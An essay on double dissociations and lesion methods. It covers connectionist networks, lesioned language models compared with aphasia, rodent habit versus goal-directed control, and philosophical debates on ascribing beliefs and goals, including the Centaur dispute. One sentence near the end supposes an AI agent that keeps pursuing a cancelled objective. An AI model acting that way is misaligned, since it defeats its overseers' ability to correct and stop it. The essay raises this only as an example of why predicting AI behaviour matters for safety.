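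Suppose an output counts as correct when it exceeds 0.9, which requires a total input above 2.2. A regular item might produce a total of 8 and an exception a total of 4. In a large network, each connection supplies only a small part of the total, so random damage shrinks both totals by about the same proportion. Halving them gives 4 and 2, so only the exception fails. The regular item cannot fail first if both totals shrink by the same proportion. In a small network, a single connection can supply more than the whole total while others partly cancel it, so removing it can make either kind of item fail. Bullinaria found that a network may need tens or hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units to avoid this.

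Large networks can still show opposite deficits if something offsets the advantage of regular items. Frequent practice can do this, because it also pushes an item further past the required level. In later simulations, Bullinaria presented exceptions about 30 times as often as regular items. Light damage then harmed the regular items more, while heavy damage harmed the exceptions more. Neuropsychologists call this a resource artefact, because the two tasks draw on one resource in different ways and the amount of damage determines which of them suffers more.

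Opposite deficits can also come from differences in learning. McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, trained a network to produce past tenses. The intact network got every verb right. A copy that lost 80% of its connections before training got 75% of regular verbs and 22% of irregular ones right. Another copy kept all its connections, but 60% of its training examples lacked the regular ending. It got 38% of regular verbs and 97% of irregular ones right.

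### Damage in two places in a reading network

In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) examined how damage to different parts of a network produced opposite deficits. The network came from *Deep dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) and modeled patients who make errors of meaning, such as reading "forest" as "tree". It had learned to derive the meanings of 40 words from their letters, and then their pronunciations from their meanings. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words. A group of "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units and turned a rough first approximation into the correct meaning.

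Cutting connections on the way from letters to meaning mainly impaired the reading of abstract words, while cutting connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired the reading of concrete ones. Concrete words give the clean-up units many features, so the network relies heavily on those units to read them. Abstract words provide few features, so reading them depends more on a good signal from the letters. Both kinds of word still use both sets of connections. Patients show similar contrasts. One read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete words, while another read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete words.

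Bullinaria sees no conflict with the earlier work in *Dissociation in Connectionist Systems*, because the two damaged places contribute to the two kinds of word to different degrees. On this view, the disagreement is mostly about whether to call such a place a module. That seems fair, but Plaut's main point still holds. A researcher who knew only the deficits would probably have proposed separate systems for concrete and abstract words, though the network has neither system.

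The deficits didn't reliably indicate where the damage was, either. Malharin and Magnuson (2023) write in *Double dissociations emerge in a "flat" attractor network* that random damage to either pathway in Plaut's network could produce either deficit. They trained ten simpler networks that mapped the sounds of words directly to their meanings. When they cut connections between sound and meaning, some copies did worse on concrete words and others on abstract words, whether they had cut 10% of the connections or 80%. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* attributes apparent double dissociations in a single network to the tails of a bell curve. With enough damaged copies, some will happen to do badly on the first task and some on the second, and a researcher who picks the two most striking cases will find a double dissociation.

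In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater argues more generally that two tasks can share almost all of their machinery and still dissociate completely if each needs one tiny part that the other doesn't. For example, one person may be allergic to prawns and another to peanuts, though nobody has a separate digestive system for each food. Chater still thinks brain damage can be informative, because even a single deficit can be strong evidence against a whole class of models if none of them can reproduce it.

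### What the rodent experiments add

Damage to the dorsolateral striatum (DLS) and damage to the posterior dorsomedial striatum (DMS) have had opposite effects on habits and goal-directed control in many groups of rodents. Picking out extreme individuals could explain a contrast between one rat that had lost its habits and another that had lost its goal-directed control, but it can't explain a pattern found across many groups. A resource artefact is also a poor explanation, because the location of the damage matters even when its amount doesn't differ, as in Hart and colleagues' disconnection experiment.

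Reversibly silencing the DLS makes an overtrained mouse act on knowledge of the outcome that it already had but wasn't using. Damage to the reading and past-tense networks only made them worse at something. The mouse learned with its whole brain working, so poorer learning of the kind McClelland and Lupyan simulated can't explain the change. The result suggests that one process had been overriding another, which a pair of opposite deficits doesn't show by itself.

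By Chater's argument, the lesions show only that each kind of control needs something that the other doesn't, and the two striatal loops may still share most of what a lever press requires. The rodent experiments also differ from a textbook double dissociation, because the opposite effects usually appear on one measure, sensitivity to devaluation, rather than on two tasks. A single controller could in principle produce these opposite effects if some regions raised its sensitivity to outcomes and others lowered it. But it would need another basis for pressing the lever when that sensitivity was zero, so it would still contain two sources of control.

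### Lesioned language models

In 2026, several groups damaged language models and compared the results with aphasia, the loss of language abilities after brain damage. In Broca's aphasia, speech is effortful and its grammar breaks down, while in Wernicke's aphasia it is fluent but makes little sense.

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, studied five transformers with about a billion parameters each. Each transformer layer has attention heads and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. The researchers set some or all of the weights in one part of one layer to zero, had the model answer 20 prompts, and used another language model to check each answer for 21 symptoms.

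Attention and feed-forward lesions produced symptoms about equally often, in 56.8% and 59.4% of answers respectively, but the mix of symptoms differed. Feed-forward lesions led to more answers that were vague, formulaic or off-topic, while attention lesions did relatively more harm to fluency and word forms. The difference was modest. The two symptom profiles were 3.7 percentage points apart overall, or 8.1 when the researchers removed a part completely. The difference recurred across all three model families.

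This shows that the two parts contribute differently, but engineers had designed them to do different things, so it is poor evidence that training creates divisions nobody planned. The damaged models also didn't closely resemble patients. Their answers got stuck in repetition 43.4% of the time, compared with 10.9% for the human speech samples, and the models' symptoms clustered much less than the patients' did.

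*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looked for selective circuits within attention. The researchers trained a classifier to tell several kinds of aphasic speech from healthy speech and from garbled machine output. They asked a model to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a sandwich, and switched off one attention head at a time to find the heads whose loss made its answer most resemble a given type of aphasia. They then switched off more and more of these heads until the classifier gave that type a probability above 0.5, and restored any that weren't needed.

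Lesioning heads produced Broca-like answers in 15 of 22 combinations of model and task, and Wernicke-like answers in 17. But the two kinds of lesion in the same model typically shared 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion, about three times the overlap expected by chance. If lesioning a head made an answer more Broca-like, it usually made the answer more Wernicke-like too.

The selectivity also failed to carry over to new prompts. The lesions damaged the answers, but only one of 184 such answers showed the intended type of aphasia. The search had found heads whose removal changed one answer in a particular way, which is a much weaker result than finding the part of the model responsible for grammar or meaning.

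### Dense models and mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model is already divided into parts, so lesions might separate its functions more cleanly. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared OLMoE, which uses 8 of 64 experts per layer for each token, with OLMo, a similar model without experts. The researchers fine-tuned both on transcripts from people with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia and recorded which components contributed most to learning each type. They then disabled up to 2% of those components in the original models and gave the models a text version of a clinical language test.

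In OLMo, the components linked to the two types of aphasia had similar roles in a test of grammar, and removing either set eventually lowered the clinical score by about the same amount. In OLMoE, the two sets had more distinct roles, and removing the Wernicke-linked experts lowered the score faster. Wang and colleagues conclude that experts make functions easier to locate.

The evidence for this is limited. A faster fall in one overall score could mean that the Wernicke-linked experts matter more for everything, whereas a double dissociation would require opposite effects on two abilities. The study also compares whole experts in one model with much smaller groups of units in the other, so this size difference may explain part of the result. The Command A+ result counts against a clean separation.

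Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, found a more selective pattern in six multilingual models without relying on experts. They used each model's activity to predict brain scans of people listening to a story in English, Chinese or French. Removing weights that mattered especially for one language mainly worsened predictions for native speakers of that language, and the three languages remained distinct in the model's activity. Removing weights that mattered for all three languages reduced prediction accuracy by 60% across the brain. A network trained as a single set of weights can therefore have a large shared core that contains some specialised weights.

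Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, instead reasoned from what their model lacked, a stage for assembling speech sounds. When they disturbed the weights of this picture-naming model, six of eight kinds of response tended to occur on the same pictures as in 88 patients, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.50. The two kinds they expected to depend on speech sounds showed no reliable match. They take this as evidence that people choose words and assemble sounds in separable stages. But a model that can't assemble sounds would probably fail to match those errors even if people did both in a single stage. Similarly, if a network that never receives an outcome's value fails a devaluation test, its failure doesn't show that goal-directed control is a separate system in animals.

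### Random lesions as a control

Enough damage of almost any kind will lower performance, usually on difficult tasks before easy ones. Researchers therefore compare a targeted lesion with a random lesion of the same size. Wang and colleagues found that the models did fairly well after random lesions at the highest dose, while targeted lesions of the same size lowered their scores considerably. This rules out the explanation that losing any 2% of the components is harmful.

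Doing more damage than a random lesion doesn't show that the targeted components have a particular function. Researchers usually choose targets because they matter, so removing them will harm performance on nearly everything more than removing random components. Cui and colleagues also used a random lesion as a control. In one of their models, removing 1% of the shared weights raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, a level at which a model will fail at almost any task.

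A stricter control would match the amount of harm rather than the number of weights. Researchers could enlarge a random lesion, or one aimed at an unrelated ability, until it harmed a neutral task as much as the targeted lesion did. If the targeted lesion still had a distinctive effect, general damage couldn't explain it. Roll and colleagues acknowledge that they did not perfectly match the attention and feed-forward lesions in this way.

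Attempts to reverse a lesion need controls too. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* tried to undo each lesion by removing a pattern of activity associated with the type of aphasia. The aphasia-like answer disappeared in 53 of 54 cases, but removing a random pattern did the same in 50 or 51. Nearly all of the "recovered" answers were garbled.

### How back-up routes hide a component's role

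Removing an important component can also have little effect. Suppose two parts of a network each add 3 to the score for pressing a lever, and the probability of pressing is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z is the total score. With both parts, z is 6 and the probability is 0.998. Removing one part lowers the probability only to 0.953, while removing both lowers it to 0.5. A researcher who removed one part at a time would conclude that neither matters much, although together they account for all of the network's preference for pressing.

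Large language models seem to have a lot of this redundancy. Roll and colleagues found that damaging a single layer of a model with seven billion parameters caused no detectable symptoms. Damaging several layers at once brought back the difference between attention and feed-forward lesions. Damaging 25% of the weights in one feed-forward part made the model repeat itself in 41% of answers, compared with 2% for one attention part.

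Further learning can also hide a part's role. When Bullinaria and Chater let networks with spare units continue training after damage, the networks recovered completely and the dissociations vanished. This kind of compensation also complicates studies of permanent lesions in animals. In artificial networks, researchers can prevent it by freezing the weights, though the remaining parts can still make up for a loss immediately.

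Two tasks that normally use the same parts of a system can also dissociate just because they have different back-ups. In one of Chater's examples, a person normally uses their legs and right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. If their right hand is injured, they can pick fruit with the left but can't write. If their legs are injured, they can write sitting down but can't reach the fruit.

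Random damage is also a poor way to find a real division. Bullinaria and Chater imagine a network of 400 units in which two skills each have 100 units of their own and share the rest. Removing five units at random spares all 100 of a given skill's own units about 24% of the time, but removing 20 does so only about 0.3% of the time. Brain damage is more likely to affect one skill selectively because neurons with similar functions often lie close together, whereas related units in an artificial network may be anywhere.

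### A lesion test for habit and goal-directed control

All of these language-model studies measured language or predictions of brain activity during language, and none devalued an outcome. Moskovitz and colleagues removed a network and then tested rigid and flexible behaviour, but they had built that network as a separate one. A test of a network built without separate parts would have to find a division that training had produced.

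The researchers could train one network to decide whether to press a lever in two simulated rooms. Its input would include the room, the lever, the food the lever produces, and that food's current value. In the varied room, the foods and their values would change throughout training. In the familiar room, training would last much longer, and the lever would always produce a food worth having. The researchers would then freeze the weights, change the input to show that the food is now worthless, and measure pressing without reward. The experiment could continue only if the intact network pressed less in the varied room but kept pressing in the familiar one, a contrast Gremel and Costa found in individual mice.

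The next step would be to look for one set of components whose removal eliminates the adjustment in the varied room, and another whose removal restores it in the familiar room. The press probabilities below are invented.

| Network | Familiar room, food valued | Familiar room, food devalued | Varied room, food valued | Varied room, food devalued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
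| Without the proposed goal components | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Without the proposed habit components | 0.88 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| With the familiar response merely broken | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The second and third rows together would correspond to the rodent results. The last row shows why the researchers would also have to report pressing for valued food. That network presses less for devalued food in the familiar room than the intact network does, but it also presses less for valued food, so it has lost a habit without gaining any sensitivity to the outcome.

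The result in the third row requires a network that can already use the food's value in the familiar room but is prevented from doing so. Overtrained rodents evidently keep this ability. A network might never have learned to use the food's value in that room. If so, removing the habit components would produce a result similar to the one in the last row.

Researchers would have to choose which components to lesion using one set of levers and foods and test the lesions on another, because the aphasia-like lesions worked on the answers used to find them but hardly ever on new ones. They should repeat the experiment in many networks with different random starting weights and report all the results, not only the clearest. Gradually increasing the damage would help detect a resource artefact, in which the deficit changes direction as the lesion grows. They would also need lesions that do equal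 harm to a neutral task, and lesions of several components at once in case some components have back-ups.

Some checks could follow the rodent experiments more closely. Researchers could add a second output to the network for the food's current value. If this output stayed accurate after the goal components were removed, the network would resemble the rats without prelimbic cortex, which registered the devaluation but kept pressing. Researchers could also silence components only while the network processes which lever produces which food, or only while it selects a lever. In the lens study, which used a version of this method, restoring the disabled heads while the model processed the prompt undid the effects of 53 of the 54 lesions, even though the heads stayed off while the model generated its answer.

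Even if no lesion separated the two kinds of behaviour, the network might have two procedures that share components, like the memorising and counting circuits that Gibson and colleagues traced. Researchers could then intervene on patterns of activity instead of whole components. In the lens study, adding a pattern associated with one type of aphasia produced that type in 67 of 153 answers to new prompts, while lesioning attention heads in the same models did so in only 1 of 139.

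A double dissociation would show that the network has parts that researchers can remove separately, but it wouldn't show that the flexible part plans, because a fixed rule can also respond to a food's value. To test for planning, researchers would need to repeat the lesions with new pairings of levers and foods, and with changes in the route from lever to food.

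## Arguments about when a behavioural contrast names a mechanism

Lesions and probes matter only if "habit" and "goal-directed" describe what happens inside an animal or a network. Some philosophers hold that words such as "belief" and "goal" don't describe internal processes, and that a description using them is correct if it predicts behaviour well. Others require the behaviour to have the right internal cause, or to come from parts that an experimenter could change separately. The same network can count as goal-directed by one standard and not by another.

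### Prediction as the only requirement

The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term "intentional stance" for predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He held that anything whose behaviour can be predicted well this way "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in *AI Wellbeing*, 2025). Philosophers call this view interpretationism, and Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied it to language models in 2025. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes their definition, under which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough.

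An interpretationist can distinguish habit from goal-directed action without looking inside the system. If a rat stops pressing a lever for sucrose once it has become averse to sucrose, we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it knows what pressing brings and no longer wants it. If an overtrained rat keeps pressing for sucrose it would refuse, that assumption fails, and we predict better by assuming that it presses when it sees the lever. On this view, behaviour is habitual when we can no longer predict it from what the system believes and wants.

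One objection is that very simple systems qualify. A network that presses whenever an input of 1 signals that sucrose is desirable behaves as though it wanted sucrose, but "it presses when the signal is on" predicts its behaviour equally well and assumes much less. An interpretationist can reply that the psychological description has to do better than simpler ones. *AI Wellbeing* gives an example where it does, in which a language model controls a simulated character that organises a Valentine's Day party. Little connects the character's many conversations that day except the goal of holding the party.

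Another objection draws on the philosopher Ned Block's thought experiment about Blockhead, a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each reply in a table of all possible exchanges. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that language models are not Blockheads, because they produce text absent from their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. But a small Blockhead is easy to build for a simple experiment. If the experiment has two rooms and a food that is either wanted or unwanted, a table of four press rates could reproduce any contrast between rigid and flexible behaviour.

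Some philosophers therefore look at both behaviour and internal states. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that language models meet key conditions from several theories of internal representation. They are less certain whether the models also have the dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

### Requiring a belief and a desire

Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, defend a stricter standard that they proposed in 1990. Under this standard, an animal's action should be explained by beliefs and desires only if experiments show that it results from a rational interaction between a belief about what the action causes and a desire for that outcome. Dickinson and Bernard Balleine later added that the animal must represent the outcome while it acts, a condition that Shea, Krug and Tobler (2008) describe in *Conceptual representations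 in goal-directed decision making*.

Heyes and Dickinson worried that people explain almost anything in terms of beliefs and desires, even sunflowers turning towards the sun. Evolution has fitted animals to their usual surroundings, so their behaviour there looks rational whether or not they reason. Researchers therefore have to test animals in situations where the usual relations between actions and outcomes no longer hold. The same argument applies to trained networks, because a network that follows a stored rule can look just like one that works out consequences when the inputs resemble its training data.

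Heyes and Dickinson illustrate this with a pigeon that had learned that a small visual stimulus signalled food, and pecked at it. The experimenter then withheld the food whenever the pigeon pecked. Pecking died away, so food again followed the stimulus, and the pigeon resumed pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff had objected that animals in such experiments might still reasonably believe that approaching food works. In one experiment, chicks that kept approaching a food bowl still got food about 30% of the time. Heyes and Dickinson replied that this can't explain the cycles. If the pigeon believed that pecking produced food, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief, but getting food this way made the pigeon start pecking again.

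The pigeon's pecking isn't a habit in the sense used for overtrained rats either, because it faded once the stimulus stopped predicting food. Butterfill notes in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* that behaviour without a purpose includes reflexes, learned responses to stimuli and some actions that earn rewards, and that these may have nothing in common. A network that fails a test of goal-directed control may likewise be doing any of several things.

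Heyes and Dickinson accept that the belief-and-desire standard can also give false negatives. As with the rats that became less hungry, a shift from hunger to thirst changes how rats work for sucrose solution only if they have previously consumed both it and food pellets while thirsty.

Heyes and Dickinson's standard concerns the internal causes of an action, but their evidence is behavioural. It can show that an action depends on both knowledge and desire without showing how the animal combines them. A learner that uses the successor representation would pass the same tests as one that plans step by step.

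### Same task, different algorithm

In 1982, the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can explain a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers the steps it takes and how it represents the information. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the steps. For example, a cash register computes sums. It could do so in decimal or binary, and a child with a pencil could follow the same steps as its circuits.

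The planner and the successor-representation learner can both be described at the computational level as choosing the action whose outcome is currently worth most. They differ at the algorithmic level, so telling them apart requires a test such as a change of route.

How a system stores its knowledge also belongs to the algorithmic level. Shea and colleagues give the example of a Chinese restaurant where the waiter writes "142" for Sichuan beef with rice and "147" for beef in oyster sauce with noodles. No part of either number stands for beef, so the chef can't tell from the digits how many portions of beef the order needs. A network could similarly store one code for "the left lever brings sucrose" and an unrelated code for "the right lever brings sucrose". Learning that sucrose had lost its value might then change how the network used one lever but not the other.

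Two systems can also share an algorithm and differ in anatomy. Suppose two networks decide whether to press a lever in a familiar room and in a varied one. Each computes a goal signal, g, which is 1 when the food is wanted and −1 when it isn't, and a habit signal, k, which is 6 in the familiar room and 0 in the varied one. The probability of pressing is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where

z = 3g + k

In the divided network, one unit carries g and another carries k. In the mixed network, the first unit carries g + k and the second carries g − k. The mixed network doubles the first unit's activity and adds the second's, which gives the same score:

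2(g + k) + (g − k) = 3g + k

The two networks behave identically, but removing a unit eliminates one of the signals in the divided network and disturbs both in the mixed network.

### Changing one part at a time

Philosophers who study mechanisms often test a proposed part by asking what would happen if someone changed it. James Woodward holds that X causes Y if an intervention that affects Y only through X would change Y. He also expects a good causal description to divide a system into relationships that someone could disrupt one at a time. Carl Craver similarly argues that changing a real part of a mechanism should change the behaviour of the whole system, and that getting the system to produce that behaviour should change the part.

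Millière and Buckner describe how researchers apply this approach to language models. When researchers erased information about whether a noun is singular or plural from a model's activity, the model became worse at matching verbs to their subjects, which is strong evidence that it had been using that information. Millière and Buckner define a circuit as the part of a network that causes its behaviour on a task.

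An intervention can remove a signal instead of a unit. In the mixed network, an experimenter can remove the goal signal by subtracting g from the activity of both units, which leaves k and −k and gives a score of 2k − k = k. The experimenter can remove the habit signal by subtracting k from the first unit and adding it to the second, which leaves g in both units and gives a score of 3g. The table gives the resulting probabilities of pressing.

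| Change | Familiar room, food wanted | Familiar room, food unwanted | Varied room, food wanted | Varied room, food unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Remove the first unit | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Remove the second unit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Remove the goal signal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Remove the habit signal | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

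Removing the habit signal makes the network sensitive to the food's value in the familiar room, much as silencing the dorsolateral striatum (DLS) does in an overtrained mouse. Lesioning either unit alone doesn't have this effect. A researcher who removed only whole units would therefore wrongly conclude that habit and goal-directed control were inseparable, although they are separate variables in the algorithm. Two signals can be functionally separate even when they use all the same units.

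A behavioural contrast doesn't establish functional separation either. A table of four stored press rates would reproduce the top row exactly with no goal signal or habit signal. With ten levers and 20 foods, the table would need 800 entries, and changing an entry would affect only one combination of room, lever, food and value. Fang and Rajan's maze transformer is a more realistic example, since a single procedure seems to produce both its default moves and its exceptions.

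A large network contains so many patterns of activity that a researcher searching through them may find one that has the desired effect on a few examples by chance. Smolin and Wilder describe a similar problem in attributing beliefs. A single number can encode any behaviour if the rules for decoding it are flexible enough, so they restrict those rules in advance. The safeguard for a network, as for lesions, is to test the pattern on new levers and foods.

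Passing this test doesn't show what a pattern represents. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that tools for examining a network's internals can't by themselves identify beliefs or desires, and that behaviour should come first. In the mixed network, g might represent the food's value to the network or only whether a light is on. To find out, an experimenter would have to change the food's value in new ways and see whether g changed with it.

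### The Centaur dispute

A recent dispute about Centaur concerns how much we can infer about mechanism from a match with human behaviour. Marcel Binz and colleagues created Centaur by fine-tuning the language model Llama 3.1 70B on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments transcribed into text. They present it as a candidate for a unified model of human cognition. In the two-step task, it predicted people's choices even when the cover story changed from spaceships to magic carpets. When Centaur performed the task itself, its runs ranged from model-free to model-based in much the same proportions as people's.

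Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *TAMING THE CENTAUR(S) WITH LAPITHS*, accept that Centaur predicts human choices very well but object to inferring from this that it works as people do, an inference they call the ascription fallacy. Centaur's training rewarded it for agreeing with human choices, so we should expect agreement whatever mechanism it uses. Some of the other evidence adds little because it comes from the same predictions. For example, uncertainty in Centaur's predictions accounts for much of the variation in people's response times. But people respond more slowly when a choice is less certain, so any model that predicts their choices well should show the same relationship.

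Da Pelo and colleagues list four requirements for performing the two-step task as people do, and judge that Centaur meets only one. It meets the requirement to keep earlier events available, because the whole session is in its input. It doesn't adjust its weights after each reward, and its memory isn't limited to three or four items as people's is. They also conclude that it doesn't plan, because nothing in its design explicitly combines transition probabilities with the values of later states.

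These judgements are based on Centaur's design, not on an examination of its activity, and two of them are open to question. The requirement to adjust weights concerns how learning is implemented. The Google DeepMind networks learned from each reward while their weights were frozen, so Centaur might also update its estimates through changes in its activity. A network can also learn to represent transition probabilities that its design doesn't specify. Fang and Rajan's transformers assembled a map of an unfamiliar grid from their input, though nobody had built one into them. Researchers would need to decode and alter any estimates of the transitions in Centaur to find out whether it uses them.

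The requirements also assume that people combine model-free and model-based learning. If people instead use action sequences or the successor representation, Centaur could fail the four requirements and still resemble people, or meet them all and work differently.

Da Pelo and colleagues also tested general-purpose language models that had not been trained on the human choices. They measured fit by the average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the choices people made. The last column converts it into a typical probability.

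| Model | Average negative log-likelihood | Typical probability given to a person's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, with a file of rewards | 0.54 | 58% |
| GPT-5.1, with a file of rewards | 0.55 | 58% |
| Hybrid of model-based and model-free learning | 0.61 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1, without fine-tuning | 0.63 | 53% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, current rewards removed | 0.669 | 51% |
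| GPT-5.1, current rewards removed | 0.688 | 50% |
| Guessing between two options | 0.693 | 50% |

The difference between Centaur and Llama 4 Maverick was not statistically significant (p = 0.095), but this doesn't show that they were equally good. The researchers also estimated the probabilities differently for the two models. More importantly, the file given to Maverick and GPT-5.1 contained information that people didn't have, including which choices would be rewarded on the current trial. Without that information, both models did little better than guessing. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ordinary language models can predict people as well as Centaur from the same information.

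A model that could look up the rewards in advance predicted people's choices better than the hybrid learning model did, although no participant could have chosen that way. This is good evidence against inferring the mechanism behind people's choices from how well a model fits them.

Binz and colleagues also reported that Centaur's internal activity predicted brain activity during the task, with a correlation of up to about 0.37. Da Pelo and colleagues asked general-purpose models to write down an activity level for each of 14 brain regions at every decision. The average correlation with the human scans reached 0.93, but the models had seen an example of typical levels and may largely have copied it. The two correlations measure different things, so the second result doesn't directly undermine Centaur's, but it shows that a high correlation across regions can be very easy to obtain.

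No artificial system will match people in every respect. Da Pelo and colleagues quote an old remark that the best model of a cat is "another, or preferably the same, cat". Researchers therefore have to decide which similarities a claim requires. Centaur could use the same algorithm as people without having neurons, but if it uses that algorithm, it should respond as people do when an experimenter changes one step of the calculation.

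### When prediction is enough

Defenders of Centaur could reply that many people use such a model only to predict what humans will do. Accurate predictions can help a researcher choose between two experimental designs whether or not Centaur plans. Likewise, someone who wants to know whether an AI agent will keep pursuing a cancelled objective may need a reliable forecast more than an account of the agent's circuits. David Chalmers's term "quasi-belief" suits this more limited purpose. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) describes the term, which Chalmers defines by behaviour and doesn't offer as a theory of what belief is.

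Smolin and Wilder show that a purely predictive test can be demanding. They gave language models 500 cases in each of three areas: kidney-disease screening, the party game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments. For each case, a model made three probability judgements and 13 decisions. The researchers then tried to predict some of these answers from the others by assuming that they all depended on a single number, the model's degree of belief.

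Some decisions differed only in how the question presented the stakes. The model was told to act if an event was more than one-third likely, to treat missing the event as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to decide whether to take a bet that won two points if the event occurred and lost one if it didn't. These are the same decision for an agent that considers only average results. If its belief is 0.4, the bet is worth 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points on average, so it should accept. If the prize fell to one point, the bet would be worth −0.2 and it should refuse. Changing the prize resembles outcome devaluation because it changes the value of the outcome but not the belief.

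Smolin and Wilder used the inferred belief to rank cases by how a model would answer. For the most capable models, they put roughly 80% to 95% of pairs in the right order. Their predictions remained accurate for wordings and subject areas they hadn't used to fit their formula. Weaker models were less consistent, and many were more reluctant to act when the same decision appeared as a bet. Smolin and Wilder leave open how the models produce this behaviour, and say that the process may be quite different from human belief.

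Even a predictive account has to specify which system it describes. Smolin and Wilder had two models each write several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. Typically, about half the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Predicting a language model's habits may therefore require knowing what it has already written, as well as which model it is.

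Predictions of behaviour are least reliable in untested situations. If researchers had only devalued rewards, the same description could predict a planner and a successor-representation learner equally well, but it would be wrong about one of them when the route to the reward changed. An interpretationist would then revise the description. That is reasonable if a mistake does little harm, but sometimes people need a reliable prediction before the unfamiliar situation arises. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers argues that AI safety depends on knowing a system's goals and its models of the world, and that researchers should interpret its mechanisms as well as its behaviour.

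Someone who wants to remove a habit without harming goal-directed control has more reason to care about mechanism. In the mixed network, press rates don't show which pattern of activity to subtract. But a developer might be able to remove the habit without knowing the pattern, by retraining the network with foods that sometimes lose their value in the familiar room. The developer would then have to test the network with new foods, because it might have learned only which of the old ones to refuse.
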